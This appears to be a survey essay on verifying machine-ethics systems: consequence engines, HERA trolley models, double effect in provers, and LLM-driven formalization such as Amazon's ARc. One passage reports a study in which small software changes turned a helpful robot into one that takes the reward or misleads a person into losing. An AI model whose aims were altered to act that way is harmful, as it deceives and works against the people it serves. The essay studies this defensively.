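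The engine's frequent reruns limit the damage from a short horizon but do not remove it. Within the 10-second horizon, A can travel 1 metre and the robots standing in for people can travel 0.7 metres. Suppose one of these robots is 12 seconds from the hole, and A needs 11 seconds to reach the hole's edge and block the robot. If A set off at once, it would arrive with a second to spare. But the engine cannot detect the danger until 2 seconds later, when the fall comes within its horizon, so A arrives a second late.

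The scores can be wrong even if they are entered correctly. A rating of 4 for a collision may suit a healthy adult but be far too low for a frail one. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues similarly note that an elderly person's frailty or the presence of a nurse can change the calculation of risk in general. A fixed score leaves out such context, and a robot that considered this context would have to perceive it correctly.

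The printed selection rule also has a gap. If the person is safely off to the right, only "ahead right" affects her, and her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because these are not all equal, the second clause applies and returns every act that scores 0 for her, including "ahead", which sends the robot into the hole for no benefit. The experiments did not expose this gap because A used the numerical score instead.

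### What the model checker proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could examine. Their version goes through the actors in order of priority, with the person first and the robot second. For actor $h$ and a set of acts $A$, it keeps

$$\text{best}(h,A)=\{a\in A \mid \hat{s}_h(a)\le \hat{s}_h(a') \text{ for every } a'\in A\},$$

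where $\hat{s}_h(a)$ is the total severity of the outcomes that the simulator predicts for $h$ if the robot does $a$. The engine applies this filter for the person and then applies it for the robot to the acts that remain. This closes the gap in the printed rule. With the person standing safely to the right, the first step keeps "ahead left", "ahead" and "stand still", and the second removes "ahead".

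When the engine adds up severities across several people, its choices depend on the exact scores. With one person, it matters only that a fall scores worse than a collision. But if a collision scores 4 points and a fatal fall scores 10, the engine would let one person fall to her death to avoid bumping gently into three people, because three collisions total 12.

To check the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues replaced the simulator with an environment that could return any report at all. There were four abstract acts, and for each the report could include or omit a fall or a collision, for the person and for the robot. That makes $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible reports, and the model checker went through them all. One of the results was

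$$\text{selected}(a_1)\wedge \text{predicted}(a_1,\text{person falls}) \;\to\; \text{predicted}(a_i,\text{person falls}) \quad\text{for } i=2,3,4.$$

The engine selects an act that it predicts will end with the person in the hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every other act. A second result is that the engine selects an act that it predicts will end with the robot in the hole only if every alternative would also put the robot there or would harm the person. No report contained more than one collision for the person, so the check could not have revealed the problem with three collisions.

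The word "predicted" appears on both sides of the formula. Suppose the simulator underestimates the robot's speed and wrongly predicts that "ahead right" would reach the person too late. Her score is then 10 for every act, the robot stands still, and she falls although it could have saved her. The formula is still true, because the robot chose the least bad act according to the simulator's predictions. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's abilities limit the performance of the whole system, and that the engine's ethical priorities come from outside it.

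The researchers also tried to prove that the people would stay safe. They needed a world small enough for a model checker to check exhaustively, so they used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot that could move to any square in one step, and two people who each had a 50% chance of stepping toward the hole at every turn. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. A weaker property did hold: a person never falls if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her.

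In the grid, the first person never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72%. This was largely because the robot tended to start by moving to the far corner, the safe point closest to its goal, which left the hole between the robot and the second person. These figures differ greatly from those in the laboratory runs, mainly because the grid is so crude. A proof about the grid is therefore poor evidence about the arena, and even poorer evidence about a street.

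The verified program also differed from the one that had driven the e-pucks. The original was written in Python and used the numerical score, while the verified version was reconstructed from the abstract description. Anyone who wants to apply the proof to the robot also has to trust that the two programs make the same choices.

### Saving the wrong person first

The second version of the engine ran on Nao robots, which are small humanoids. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, put it in a separate "Ethical Layer" that could override the robot's current destination. This version modelled people in more detail than the first. It used the direction of a person's gaze to predict which of two locations she was heading for, and assumed that she would walk there in a straight line. It then evaluated only five actions: going to either location or to one of three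 points along her path.

The layer scored an outcome by how far each party ended up from the dangerous location. For a final distance of $d$ metres, the score was

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}},$$

which is close to 0 at the danger and close to 1 half a metre or more away. If the person was in danger or had given an order, only her score counted. Otherwise, the layer added the robot's score to hers. It intervened only if the best and worst acts differed by more than 0.2. With a second Nao playing the person, the robot protected itself when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order to enter danger, and disobeyed an order when it had to stop the person from walking into danger.

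Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second person and sent the two toward different dangerous locations. The sensible plan is to stop the person closer to danger first and then go after the other. The robot instead went to the slower person, who was further from danger, and its designers had not foreseen this.

This happened because the layer scored one act at a time. Suppose, using invented distances, that the robot can stop the slow person 0.6 metres from danger, for a score of 0.97, or the fast one 0.3 metres from danger, for a score of 0.62. Whoever it does not stop reaches the danger and scores 0.08. Saving the slow person totals 1.05 and saving the fast one totals 0.70, so the layer selects the slow one. But if the robot stopped the fast person first, it might still catch the slow one 0.3 metres from danger, for a total of 1.24. The layer never evaluates that plan because its simulation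 ends after the first rescue. A longer simulation would help only if the layer also evaluated sequences of acts.

Vanderelst and Winfield expect formal verification to catch such surprises. The 2015 check would not have caught this one, because the robot chose the act with the highest predicted score. To expose the problem, someone would have to state a property about several acts in a row, such as "if the robot can save both people, it does", and check it against a model of how people move.

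### The same engine with other aims

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how easily someone could misuse such a robot. Their robot assistant helped a person, again played by a second robot, in a simple guessing game. The assistant predicted her choice and stepped in if she was about to choose wrongly. Small changes to the software turned it into a competitor that took the reward for itself, or an aggressor that misled her into losing.

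A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will harm her. A better simulator would have made the altered robots more effective, so accuracy in the rest of the trusted base offers no protection if someone tampers with the robot's aims. The component that scores outcomes therefore needs protection against deliberate change as well as honest error. In the Orange Book's terms, it must be tamper-proof. Repeating a check like the one from 2015 could reveal some harmful changes, because its formulas refer to a person's fall rather than a number. But that check takes place in a laboratory, and the robot's software could be changed afterwards.

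Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop determined hackers or designers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering. Their argument is strongest for manufacturers, because security that can keep outsiders from changing the scores does not stop a company from choosing harmful ones itself.

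### Later versions

The two groups later built a version that was easier to inspect. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put simulation, planning and ethical decisions in separate modules and added a fourth that logs what the others do. The planner proposes extra actions when the robot's ordinary options would leave the person in danger. The decision module ranks the actions by Asimov's laws, using explicit rules instead of a single total score. This module appears to be the arbiter whose check Dennis and Fisher described in 2024.

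A tool now translates the decision module's Python code into a form that the model checker can read, which narrows the gap between the robot's program and the verified one. With two candidate acts, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each of the three laws took less than a minute. With three acts, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. Many of the cases made no sense, such as act 1 being better than act 2, act 2 better than act 3, and act 3 better than act 1. No act in such a circle is best, so the module selects nothing, and a proof that it always selects something also failed. After the researchers assumed that such circles never occur, each law took about three days to check. The proof now depends on their informal but convincing argument that real distances cannot produce these circles.

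The experiments compared five acts, but the largest check covered only three. The result probably extends to five, because the module compares acts in pairs. A bigger problem for readers is that the printed formulas use the sign for "preferable" in both directions, so the module would fail at least one formula whichever way the sign is read. This looks like a misprint, since the English descriptions are clear, but anyone relying on the proof should read the formulas that the model checker received.

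Thresholds now determine some of the robot's ethical decisions. The module treats two acts as equally good for the person if both keep her further from danger than a set distance, and only then considers orders and the robot's own safety. This distance was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. In the last one, Bremner and colleagues reduced it to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured waiting longer at the meeting point, and the robot let the person get much closer to danger before stopping her. Both settings satisfied the verified laws, so the proof does not establish which is right.

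The model of the person is still simple. It assumes that she walks in a straight line toward some object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops or steers around obstacles. Bremner and colleagues list better models of human decisions as future work. Winfield, Michael and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots in their survey, all in constrained laboratory settings and far from practical use.

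Other researchers have built on the idea. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* places a consequence engine inside a robot arm's control system. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that consequence engines evaluate only single acts or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine deviates from acceptable behaviour. Whether this total would detect a dithering robot depends on what counts as a deviation, because each of A's turns toward a robot in danger was acceptable on its own.

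## One causal model judged by several moral principles

Winfield's robot and Singh's reasoner differ in almost every part, so comparing them cannot isolate what the choice of moral theory adds to the trusted base. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that allows a cleaner comparison, because it applies several moral principles in turn to a single causal model. HERA is short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". Bentzen had already used a similar model on a dilemma from Winfield's group, reducing the question of whether an act is permissible to whether a formula is true. HERA's core is a model checker that evaluates such formulas.

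### The entries in the model

HERA calls its description of a situation a causal agency model. It contains:

- the acts available to the agent, which performs exactly one of them
- the possible consequences, each either true or false
- a causal equation for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it is true
- a number for the value of each act and each consequence
- what the agent intends by each act

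The example here is the runaway trolley. It is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Lindner and colleagues write the causal equations as

$$\text{OneDies} := \text{pull} \qquad\qquad \text{FiveDie} := \neg\,\text{pull}$$

The single death has a value of −1, and its absence +1. The five deaths have a value of −5, and their absence +5. Pulling and refraining each have a value of 0 in themselves. A bystander who pulls intends that the five do not die.

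Some principles also depend on what causes what. HERA uses "but-for" causation, where $x \rightsquigarrow y$ means that $x$ and $y$ are both true, and that $y$ would be false if $x$ were forced to be false and the other equations stayed the same. Pulling causes the one death because that person would live without the pull.

### Three principles applied to the lever

The utilitarian principle compares totals. Let $U(a)$ be the summed value of every consequence, or absence of a consequence, that holds if the agent does $a$. Then

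$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff U(a) \ge U(b) \text{ for every available act } b.$$

Pulling scores $-1+5=4$ and refraining scores $1-5=-4$, so only pulling is permissible.

The 2017 paper has no separate deontological principle, but it describes giving a negative value directly to an act such as lying as a "deontologist standpoint". Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) later list deontology as a principle of its own. The simplest formula that fits is

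$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff u(a) \ge 0,$$

where $u$ is the value in the model. Both acts have a value of 0, so both are permissible.

The principle of double effect combines these concerns with intention and causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, it sometimes permits a harm as an unintended side effect of a good result, even where it would forbid the same harm as a means to that result. In HERA, an act $a$ is permissible if it meets five conditions:

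1. The act is not bad in itself: $u(a)\ge 0$.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: $u(c)\ge 0$ for every intended $c$.
3. The agent intends something good: $u(c)>0$ for some intended $c$.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no $x$ and $y$ with $x\rightsquigarrow y$, $u(x)<0$ and $u(y)>0$.
5. The outcomes that the act causes have a total value above zero.

Pulling the lever passes. The act has a value of 0, and the bystander intends only the survival of the five, which is good. The five would still be safe if the person on the side track lived, so that person's death is not a means of saving them. The total value is 4.

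The reasoner reaches this result only if it counts prevented deaths among the outcomes of pulling. The printed definition of a direct consequence covers only variables such as "five die", not their negations. Under a literal reading, the one death is the only outcome, the total is −1, and condition 5 forbids pulling. Lindner and colleagues report that pulling is permissible, so they must have meant the definition to include negations.

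The verdict on refraining is less settled under double effect. The table of verdicts marks it "not applicable", the text calls it permissible, and the formula forbids it because a person who refrains intends nothing good. The disagreement matters if pulling is forbidden, since the verdict on refraining then determines whether the robot has any permissible option.

### Changing one entry at a time

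The next table gives the verdict on pulling after a single change to the description. The broken lever case adds a background fact, "the lever works", to both equations. The utilitarian and double-effect verdicts in the top row come from Lindner and colleagues. All other verdicts in the table are calculated here from the definitions above.

| Change | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
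|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| One person on the main track instead of five | Permitted (0 against 0) | Permitted | Forbidden by condition 5 |
| Nobody on the main track | Forbidden (−1 against 1) | Permitted | Forbidden by conditions 3 and 5 |
| The lever is broken | Permitted (−4 against −4) | Permitted | Forbidden by condition 5 |
| Pulling has a value of −1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden by condition 1 |
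| The one death is what saves the five: FiveDie := ¬OneDies | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden by condition 4 |
| The bystander also intends the one death | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden by condition 2 |
| Sounding a horn would clear both tracks | Forbidden (4 against 6) | Permitted | Permitted |

The double-effect verdict changes in six of the seven altered cases, the utilitarian verdict in two, and the deontological verdict in one. These counts slightly understate how much the utilitarian principle depends on the model, because with one person on each track or a broken lever, the two acts tie and refraining, previously forbidden, becomes permissible.

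Double effect therefore requires more entries to be correct than the other two principles do. It uses the value of the act, as the deontological principle does, and the values and causal equations, as the utilitarian principle does. It also requires information that neither of them uses: what the agent intends and whether the harm is a means.

The last row is an exception. The horn saves all six people, so the utilitarian principle forbids pulling the lever. The double-effect formula evaluates each act without comparing it to the alternatives, so it permits killing one person even though sounding the horn would kill nobody. The utilitarian reasoner can go wrong here if its list of acts is incomplete, but double effect gives the wrong answer even with the full list.

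All the changes in the table turn a permission into a prohibition, but an error can also do the reverse, so double effect does not always fail safely. If the death really is what saves the five and someone enters the original equation, double effect permits an act that it should forbid.

The number of entries is also a poor guide to how hard each one is to get right. The deontological verdict depends on one number, but that number must represent the whole moral judgement about pulling a lever that kills someone.

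More conditions can even make a verdict less sensitive to the values a designer assigns. In another HERA example, a care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, exercises and becomes healthy. A designer can mark this as wrong by giving −1 to the lie or to the false belief it causes. Double effect forbids the lie either way, under condition 1 if the lie has the −1 and under condition 4 if the false belief does. The deontological formula forbids it only if the lie has the −1. If the designer gives −1 to both, removing either one leaves the double-effect verdict unchanged.

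Lindner and colleagues want robots to use several principles, partly because an act that passes several of them may be acceptable to more people, and because disagreement between them can prompt the robot to ask a human. This protects against a mistaken principle but much less against a mistaken model, since all the principles are applied to the same model. If the model wrongly places five people on the main track when it is empty, all three principles in the table permit the bystander to pull the lever, which kills one person and saves no one.

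HERA can also give reasons for its judgements. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* extracts them from the same formulas that produce the judgements. These reasons could show a person which entries in the model to check, but a reason would still be false if it cited five people on a track that was actually empty.

### Where the harm sits in the causal chain

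Condition 4 depends on which event a modeller names as the cause. Suppose the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a person in front of it. Double effect is supposed to forbid this, and it does if the model makes the survival of the five depend on that person's death. But it is the body that stops the trolley, and the person need not die for that to happen. So a modeller could reasonably write

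$$\text{Blocked} := \text{push} \qquad \text{PersonDies} := \text{Blocked} \qquad \text{FiveDie} := \neg\,\text{Blocked}$$

If something forced "PersonDies" to be false, the track would still be blocked and the five would live, so the death is now a side effect. The total is still 4, and the push meets all five conditions. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the harm is very close to the means, yet a different description can separate them.

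In HERA's boat example, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. Double effect permits this because the person would have drowned anyway, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, acknowledge that but-for causation fails in such cases. By the same test, shooting someone who is about to die of poison does not cause that person's death. The definition of "cause" is therefore part of the trusted base, since a flawed definition can produce a wrong verdict even if every equation is correct.

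Condition 4 also kept the smart home from evacuating during a fire, because its designers had assigned −1 to the lights. According to Dennis and Fisher, the developers could not agree on how to fix this. They are now inclined to treat the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights. The −1 would then apply to the electricity used, which is a side effect of the escape, and the lights themselves would be harmless.

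The same move made pushing someone in front of a trolley permissible. It seems sensible for electricity and outrageous for a death, but the formula does not distinguish the two cases. The move is also not enough to repair the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print. In that model, the intended consequence of an evacuation is that people leave the house, but the +10 is assigned to their being safe. If leaving has a value of zero, none of the intended consequences is good, and condition 3 still blocks the evacuation. Someone would also have to add safety to the list of intentions.

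Dennis and Fisher's formula also differs slightly from HERA's. It adds up the values of the consequences that are true and gives no value to their absence. Applied to the original trolley model, it gives pulling the lever a total of −1 and forbids it. Replacing "five die" with "five survive" would avoid this, but the modeller has to know that the wording matters.

### Double effect in a theorem prover

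Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, take a different approach to means and intentions. Their logic has operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and a theorem prover works from background axioms about the world. An act must not be forbidden. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. The net value must also exceed a threshold $\gamma$:

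$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

Here $\alpha_I$ contains the states the act starts, $\alpha_T$ contains the states it ends, and $\mu(f,y)$ is the value of state $f$ at time $y$. The sum runs from the moment after the act to a horizon $H$.

The threshold $\gamma$ and the horizon both add to what must be trusted. Suppose an act at time 0 produces a net benefit of 0.1 at every later moment and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the figure Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use. With a horizon of 5, the total is 0.5, which does not exceed $\gamma$. With a horizon of 6, it is 0.6, so the act passes. A longer horizon therefore makes it easier for a lasting benefit to clear a fixed threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as making the doctrine stronger, which is true of the conditions on harm, since they then cover more moments, but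 not of the benefit condition.

Their test for whether a bad effect is a means deletes every statement that mentions the objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect disappears. They tried this on two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track. In one, a switch sends the trolley toward a third person. When the statements about that person are deleted, the switch still saves the two, so the death is a side effect. In the other, the agent pushes the third person in front of the trolley. Without that person, there is nobody to push and the two die, so the death counts as a means.

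Unlike HERA's test, this one catches the push however a modeller relates the body to the death. But it is cruder in other ways, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that it becomes unintuitive if the two effects share an object. In their example, someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks. Deleting the objects also deletes the window that was going to break.

Two of the conditions are met when the prover fails to find a proof. An act counts as not forbidden if the prover finds no proof that it is forbidden, and the agent counts as not intending harm if the prover finds no proof that it intends harm. (The printed formula for "not forbidden" has an extra negation, apparently by mistake.) As with the hospital robot, a missing axiom or a search that stops too early can therefore lead the system to permit an act.

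A checker that applies double effect needs access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. The acts and their results are the same, yet only the other car complies with double effect. Asking a car for its intentions means relying on its honesty. The checker also cannot simply infer intentions from values, because a person may value winning a million dollars without intending to win it, knowing it is out of reach. In the trolley simulations, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote an obligation into the background axioms, and the prover derived from it the agent's intention to save the two people.

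They also state that an act with bad effects must be unavoidable and that the agent must prefer not to have to do it. This condition might deal with the horn, but checking it requires difficult reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances, and they left that for future work.

### Treating people as means

HERA also implements a rule from Kant that differs from the Formula of Universal Law in Singh's reasoner. It forbids treating anyone merely as a means, without also treating them as an end. Lindner and Bentzen add to the model a list of people, the goals of each act, and an "affects" entry for each act or consequence that is good or bad for someone. An act treats person $p$ as an end if at least one of its goals is good for $p$ and none is bad for $p$. The rule is then

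$$a \text{ is permissible} \iff \text{for every person } p,\ \text{Means}(p) \to \text{End}(p).$$

Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On Reading 1, an act uses $p$ as a means if something that affects $p$ helps to cause one of the act's goals. On Reading 2, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects $p$. In an earlier version with the same title, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) apply both readings to the trolley case. Reading 1 permits pulling the lever, because the person on the side track plays no part in saving the others. Reading 2 forbids it, because pulling the lever affects that person and none of the act's goals benefits them. Both readings permit refraining. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller, and in this case that choice determines whether pulling the lever is permitted.

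The affects entries can be just as decisive. In the printed trolley model, dying has an entry as bad for the person on the side track, but pulling the lever has no entry. In the model of a false promise, the act of borrowing has its own entry as bad for the lender. If a modeller followed that practice and recorded pulling as bad for the person on the side track, Reading 1 would forbid it, because the pull would affect that person and it causes the goal. The situation would be the same, but the modeller would have assigned the harm to the act rather than to its result.

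The rule's verdicts also depend on which goals are stated. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her happiness will please Celia. Everyone benefits, but the rule forbids the gift unless Alice's happiness is also one of Bob's goals. A passenger may take a taxi only if the passenger's goals include the driver earning money. Whoever writes down the goals can therefore make many harmless acts permissible or impermissible by adding or omitting a goal.

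### Learning values and switching contexts

Nallur (2020) objects in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a human has to build HERA's causal models and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change.

Lindner and colleagues had taken a step toward relaxing this for values. In their example, a robot has no information about whether people consider cakes or deaths good or bad, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation. After observing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, a utilitarian robot assigns a probability of 80% that baking a cake is permissible and 20% that killing three people is. The trusted base now includes the figure of 0.8 and the people the robot happens to observe.

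Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, built JUNO, a system that changes HERA's entries according to the context. Each context has a guard, a logical formula such as "night", and a set of updates. JUNO repeats the following cycle:

1. It receives facts from its surroundings and stores them as beliefs.
2. It starts from a default model and applies the updates of every context whose guard is true.
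3. It builds a HERA model from the result and asks which acts are permissible.
4. It selects one of those acts and performs it.

The updates can alter values, goals, facts and who is affected, but not the causal equations, so people still have to get those equations right in advance.

The default model for one smart home assigns +10 to people being able to see and −1 to using electricity. At night, when people should be asleep, the value of being able to see falls to 0. Turning on the lights is therefore worth 9 in the evening and −1 at night. If JUNO mistakes evening for night, it leaves the lights off even though the numbers for both contexts are correct. Dennis and colleagues require overlapping contexts to assign the same values, which prevents contradictory updates, but JUNO can still apply a consistent set of contexts at the wrong time.

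JUNO also has users list goals for the whole system, because they found it hard to specify them for each act. A consequence counts as a goal of an act if it is on that list and the act causes it. The paper's summary of Kant's rule drops the requirement that no goal be bad for the person. A robot that aimed both to take a patient's savings and to buy her lunch could then count as treating her as an end. The omission may be only an abbreviation, since the paper refers readers to the fuller 2018 version.

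Kant's rule only forbids acts. If the children are quiet in the evening, for example, it doesn't rank turning on the lights above evacuating the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore let a utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted acts, so the Kantian agent relies on the utilitarian values too. If the rule forbids every act, JUNO does nothing, and HERA never evaluates that default, which at the trolley switch would leave five people to die.

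Model checking does provide a useful guarantee. The checker went through every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, and proved for the utilitarian and Kantian agents that

$$\Box\big(B(\text{fire}) \to \Diamond D(\text{evacuate})\big).$$

This property means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. If a user changes the home's values and the property no longer holds, the checker can produce a sequence of contexts that leads to the failure, so people can correct a dangerous setting before there is a real fire. The paper reports no such proof for double effect, the principle under which the home did not attempt to evacuate.

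The formula sets no deadline, so an attempt an hour after the alarm would satisfy it. Its condition is also only a belief held by the agent. Dennis and colleagues assume that something outside the agent assembles the facts it receives, and when JUNO checks the guards, it treats any fact it does not believe as false. If the smoke detector has a flat battery during a fire, the fire context never becomes active and the formula remains true. If the children are noisy while a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian home then turns on the games console.

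## Language models that supply the formulas and the facts

People wrote nearly all the formulas that Singh's prover, the governors and HERA reason from, so each system can judge only the cases that someone has formalized. A large language model can translate ordinary English into logic within seconds, which researchers call autoformalization. In the usual design, the model reads a written policy and an account of a case and writes formulas for both, and a prover or solver then derives the verdict. The prover or solver is as reliable as before, but the ethical axiom, the background knowledge and the situation description may now all come from one neural network. No proof can establish that the network's formulas mean what the English meant, because the English has no formal meaning to compare them with.

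### A valid proof of the wrong verdict

Suppose a hospital has this policy: "Staff may tell a relative the patient's diagnosis if the patient has agreed. Otherwise they must not." Tom, a patient, has agreed that staff may tell his wife. His daughter phones and asks for the diagnosis. The right verdict is "prohibited", because Tom has agreed to nothing about his daughter. A language model and a solver could handle the call as follows:

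1. The model chooses a vocabulary. It uses $\text{agreed}$ for "the patient has agreed" and $\text{May}(r)$ for "staff may tell relative $r$ the diagnosis".
2. It translates the policy as $\text{agreed} \to \text{May}(r)$ and $\neg\text{agreed} \to \neg\text{May}(r)$, for every relative $r$.
3. It translates the case as $\text{agreed}$, and lists the daughter as a relative.
4. The solver derives $\text{May}(\text{daughter})$.

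The proof is valid and the premises are consistent. The mistake is in the vocabulary, which cannot record whom Tom's agreement covers. With $\text{Agreed}(r)$ in place of $\text{agreed}$, the premises would be $\text{Agreed}(\text{wife})$ and $\neg\text{Agreed}(\text{daughter})$, and the solver would derive the prohibition. The policy does not specify what the patient must agree to, so a careful human translator could make the same mistake.

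### Ethical explanations and the solver

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) applied this design to ethics in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. Their system, Logic-Explainer, reads a sentence about a wrong act, such as "I crushed the frog", and must identify which of six moral norms the act violates. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo guesses the norm, writes an explanation and translates it into Prolog, a logic programming language. A solver then tries to prove a violation.

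In the frog example, the researchers supply the rule that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The model supplies the facts that a frog is an animal, that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. None of these facts connects a pushing force with physical harm. The solver makes the connection by representing each term as a list of numbers and matching two terms if their lists are similar enough. "Pushing force" and "physical harm" score 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

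This solver is therefore not logically sound, and the table of word similarities is part of the trusted base. If the model wrote that a massage is a form of compression, the same steps would prove that massaging a dog violates the norm of care.

The system accepts an explanation as valid when the solver proves the same violation that the model guessed. Otherwise, it keeps the facts that the proof used, asks the model for missing premises and lets it revise its guess. For "I left from the prison without checking out", the solver at first found no proof. It found a proof after the model added several premises, including that leaving without permission is disobedience toward the guards. The system doesn't check whether the new premises are true.

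The researchers tested the system on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and wrongly named norms.

| Measure | Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations | Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% |
| | Logic-Explainer, no refinement | 40.4% | 31.7% |
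| | Logic-Explainer, three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% |
| Right norm (F1) | Chain of thought | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| | Logic-Explainer, no refinement | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| | Logic-Explainer, three rounds | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| | Humans | 85.1 | 83.4 |

On the hard statements, three rounds of refinement raised the share of valid explanations by 23.5 percentage points but barely improved the answers themselves, raising the F1 score by only 0.3. All 311 statements described wrong acts, so the test could not measure how often the system would classify an innocent act as wrong.

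When the researchers gave the system the correct norm in advance, it produced a verified explanation for 247 of the 311 statements within four rounds. It would be useful to repeat this with a wrong norm. If the solver verified nearly as many explanations, verification would be very weak evidence that a verdict is right.

Much of the same team replaced the Prolog solver with Isabelle/HOL in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025). Isabelle does not match words by similarity, which removes the problem with the frog proof. The tests covered everyday scenes and school science rather than ethics. Within ten rounds, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, reached a provable explanation for 95% of the everyday cases and 73% of the hardest science cases, up from 69% and 31% with the team's previous system.

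Quan and colleagues also examined samples of the translations by hand. Isabelle detects some errors, such as inconsistent variables, but it cannot detect a wrong "all" or "some". Their example is the premise "all animals are mammals", which is false but could help to prove a true conclusion about a dog. They found such quantifier errors in 6% to 18% of GPT-4o's translations and 10% to 31% of DeepSeek-V3's, depending on the dataset. (The printed table lists these figures under the older system's name, but the differences in the rows below show that they belong to the new one.)

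An extra step prompts the model to check its quantifiers against world knowledge. When the researchers removed this step for DeepSeek-V3 on one of the science sets, quantifier errors rose by 10 percentage points, to 35%. The share of explanations that Isabelle verified also rose, from 90% to 93%. This second increase is small and may be due to chance, but over-general premises make proofs easier to find. A designer who tuned the system only for its proof rate might have dropped the step.

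### What Amazon's 99% measures

Companies already use this design to check what their chatbots tell customers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Amazon's system, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives fuller results. ARc translates a company's policy into logic once, and people can correct the result. Several language models then translate the premises and conclusion of each chatbot answer. ARc marks the answer "Valid" only if the translations agree and a solver proves that the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

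In one of the paper's examples, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season. A chatbot answers no, because the price comes to $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax. Two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found a cheaper option. The policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount, and a senior who uses them gets a smaller senior discount but pays only $35.34 overall.

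An and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99%. This differs from the soundness of a logic engine. They define it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

ARc wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a score of 99.4%. The score counts only wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would get 100%. ARc approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. The researchers defend the measure as the right one for a company that handles thousands of chats a day and can send doubtful answers to an employee. But a customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 10 times in 179, or about one in 18.

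The same test includes a rare comparison with language models that judge directly. Three models, working without a solver, approved an answer only when they all agreed. They approved 366 answers correctly and 30 wrongly, so about one approval in 13 was wrong. ARc's approvals were somewhat more reliable, but it gave fewer than half as many.

Amazon's own researchers made these measurements on a test set they have not published. They produced most of the wrong answers in the set mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, and acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different. No human had corrected the policies used in this test.

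In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting ARc's translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first says that passengers who did not take a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. ARc had formalized the rule without its exceptions. It detected the error because it had also formalized the right of passengers who were denied boarding to a refund, which contradicted the rule. If it had left out that right, there would have been no contradiction, and the solver would have proved that these passengers get no refund.

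The corrections reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the 62 test cases were wrong answers, so if ARc still approved one wrong answer in ten, it would have about a 15% chance of approving none of them. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while making their corrections.

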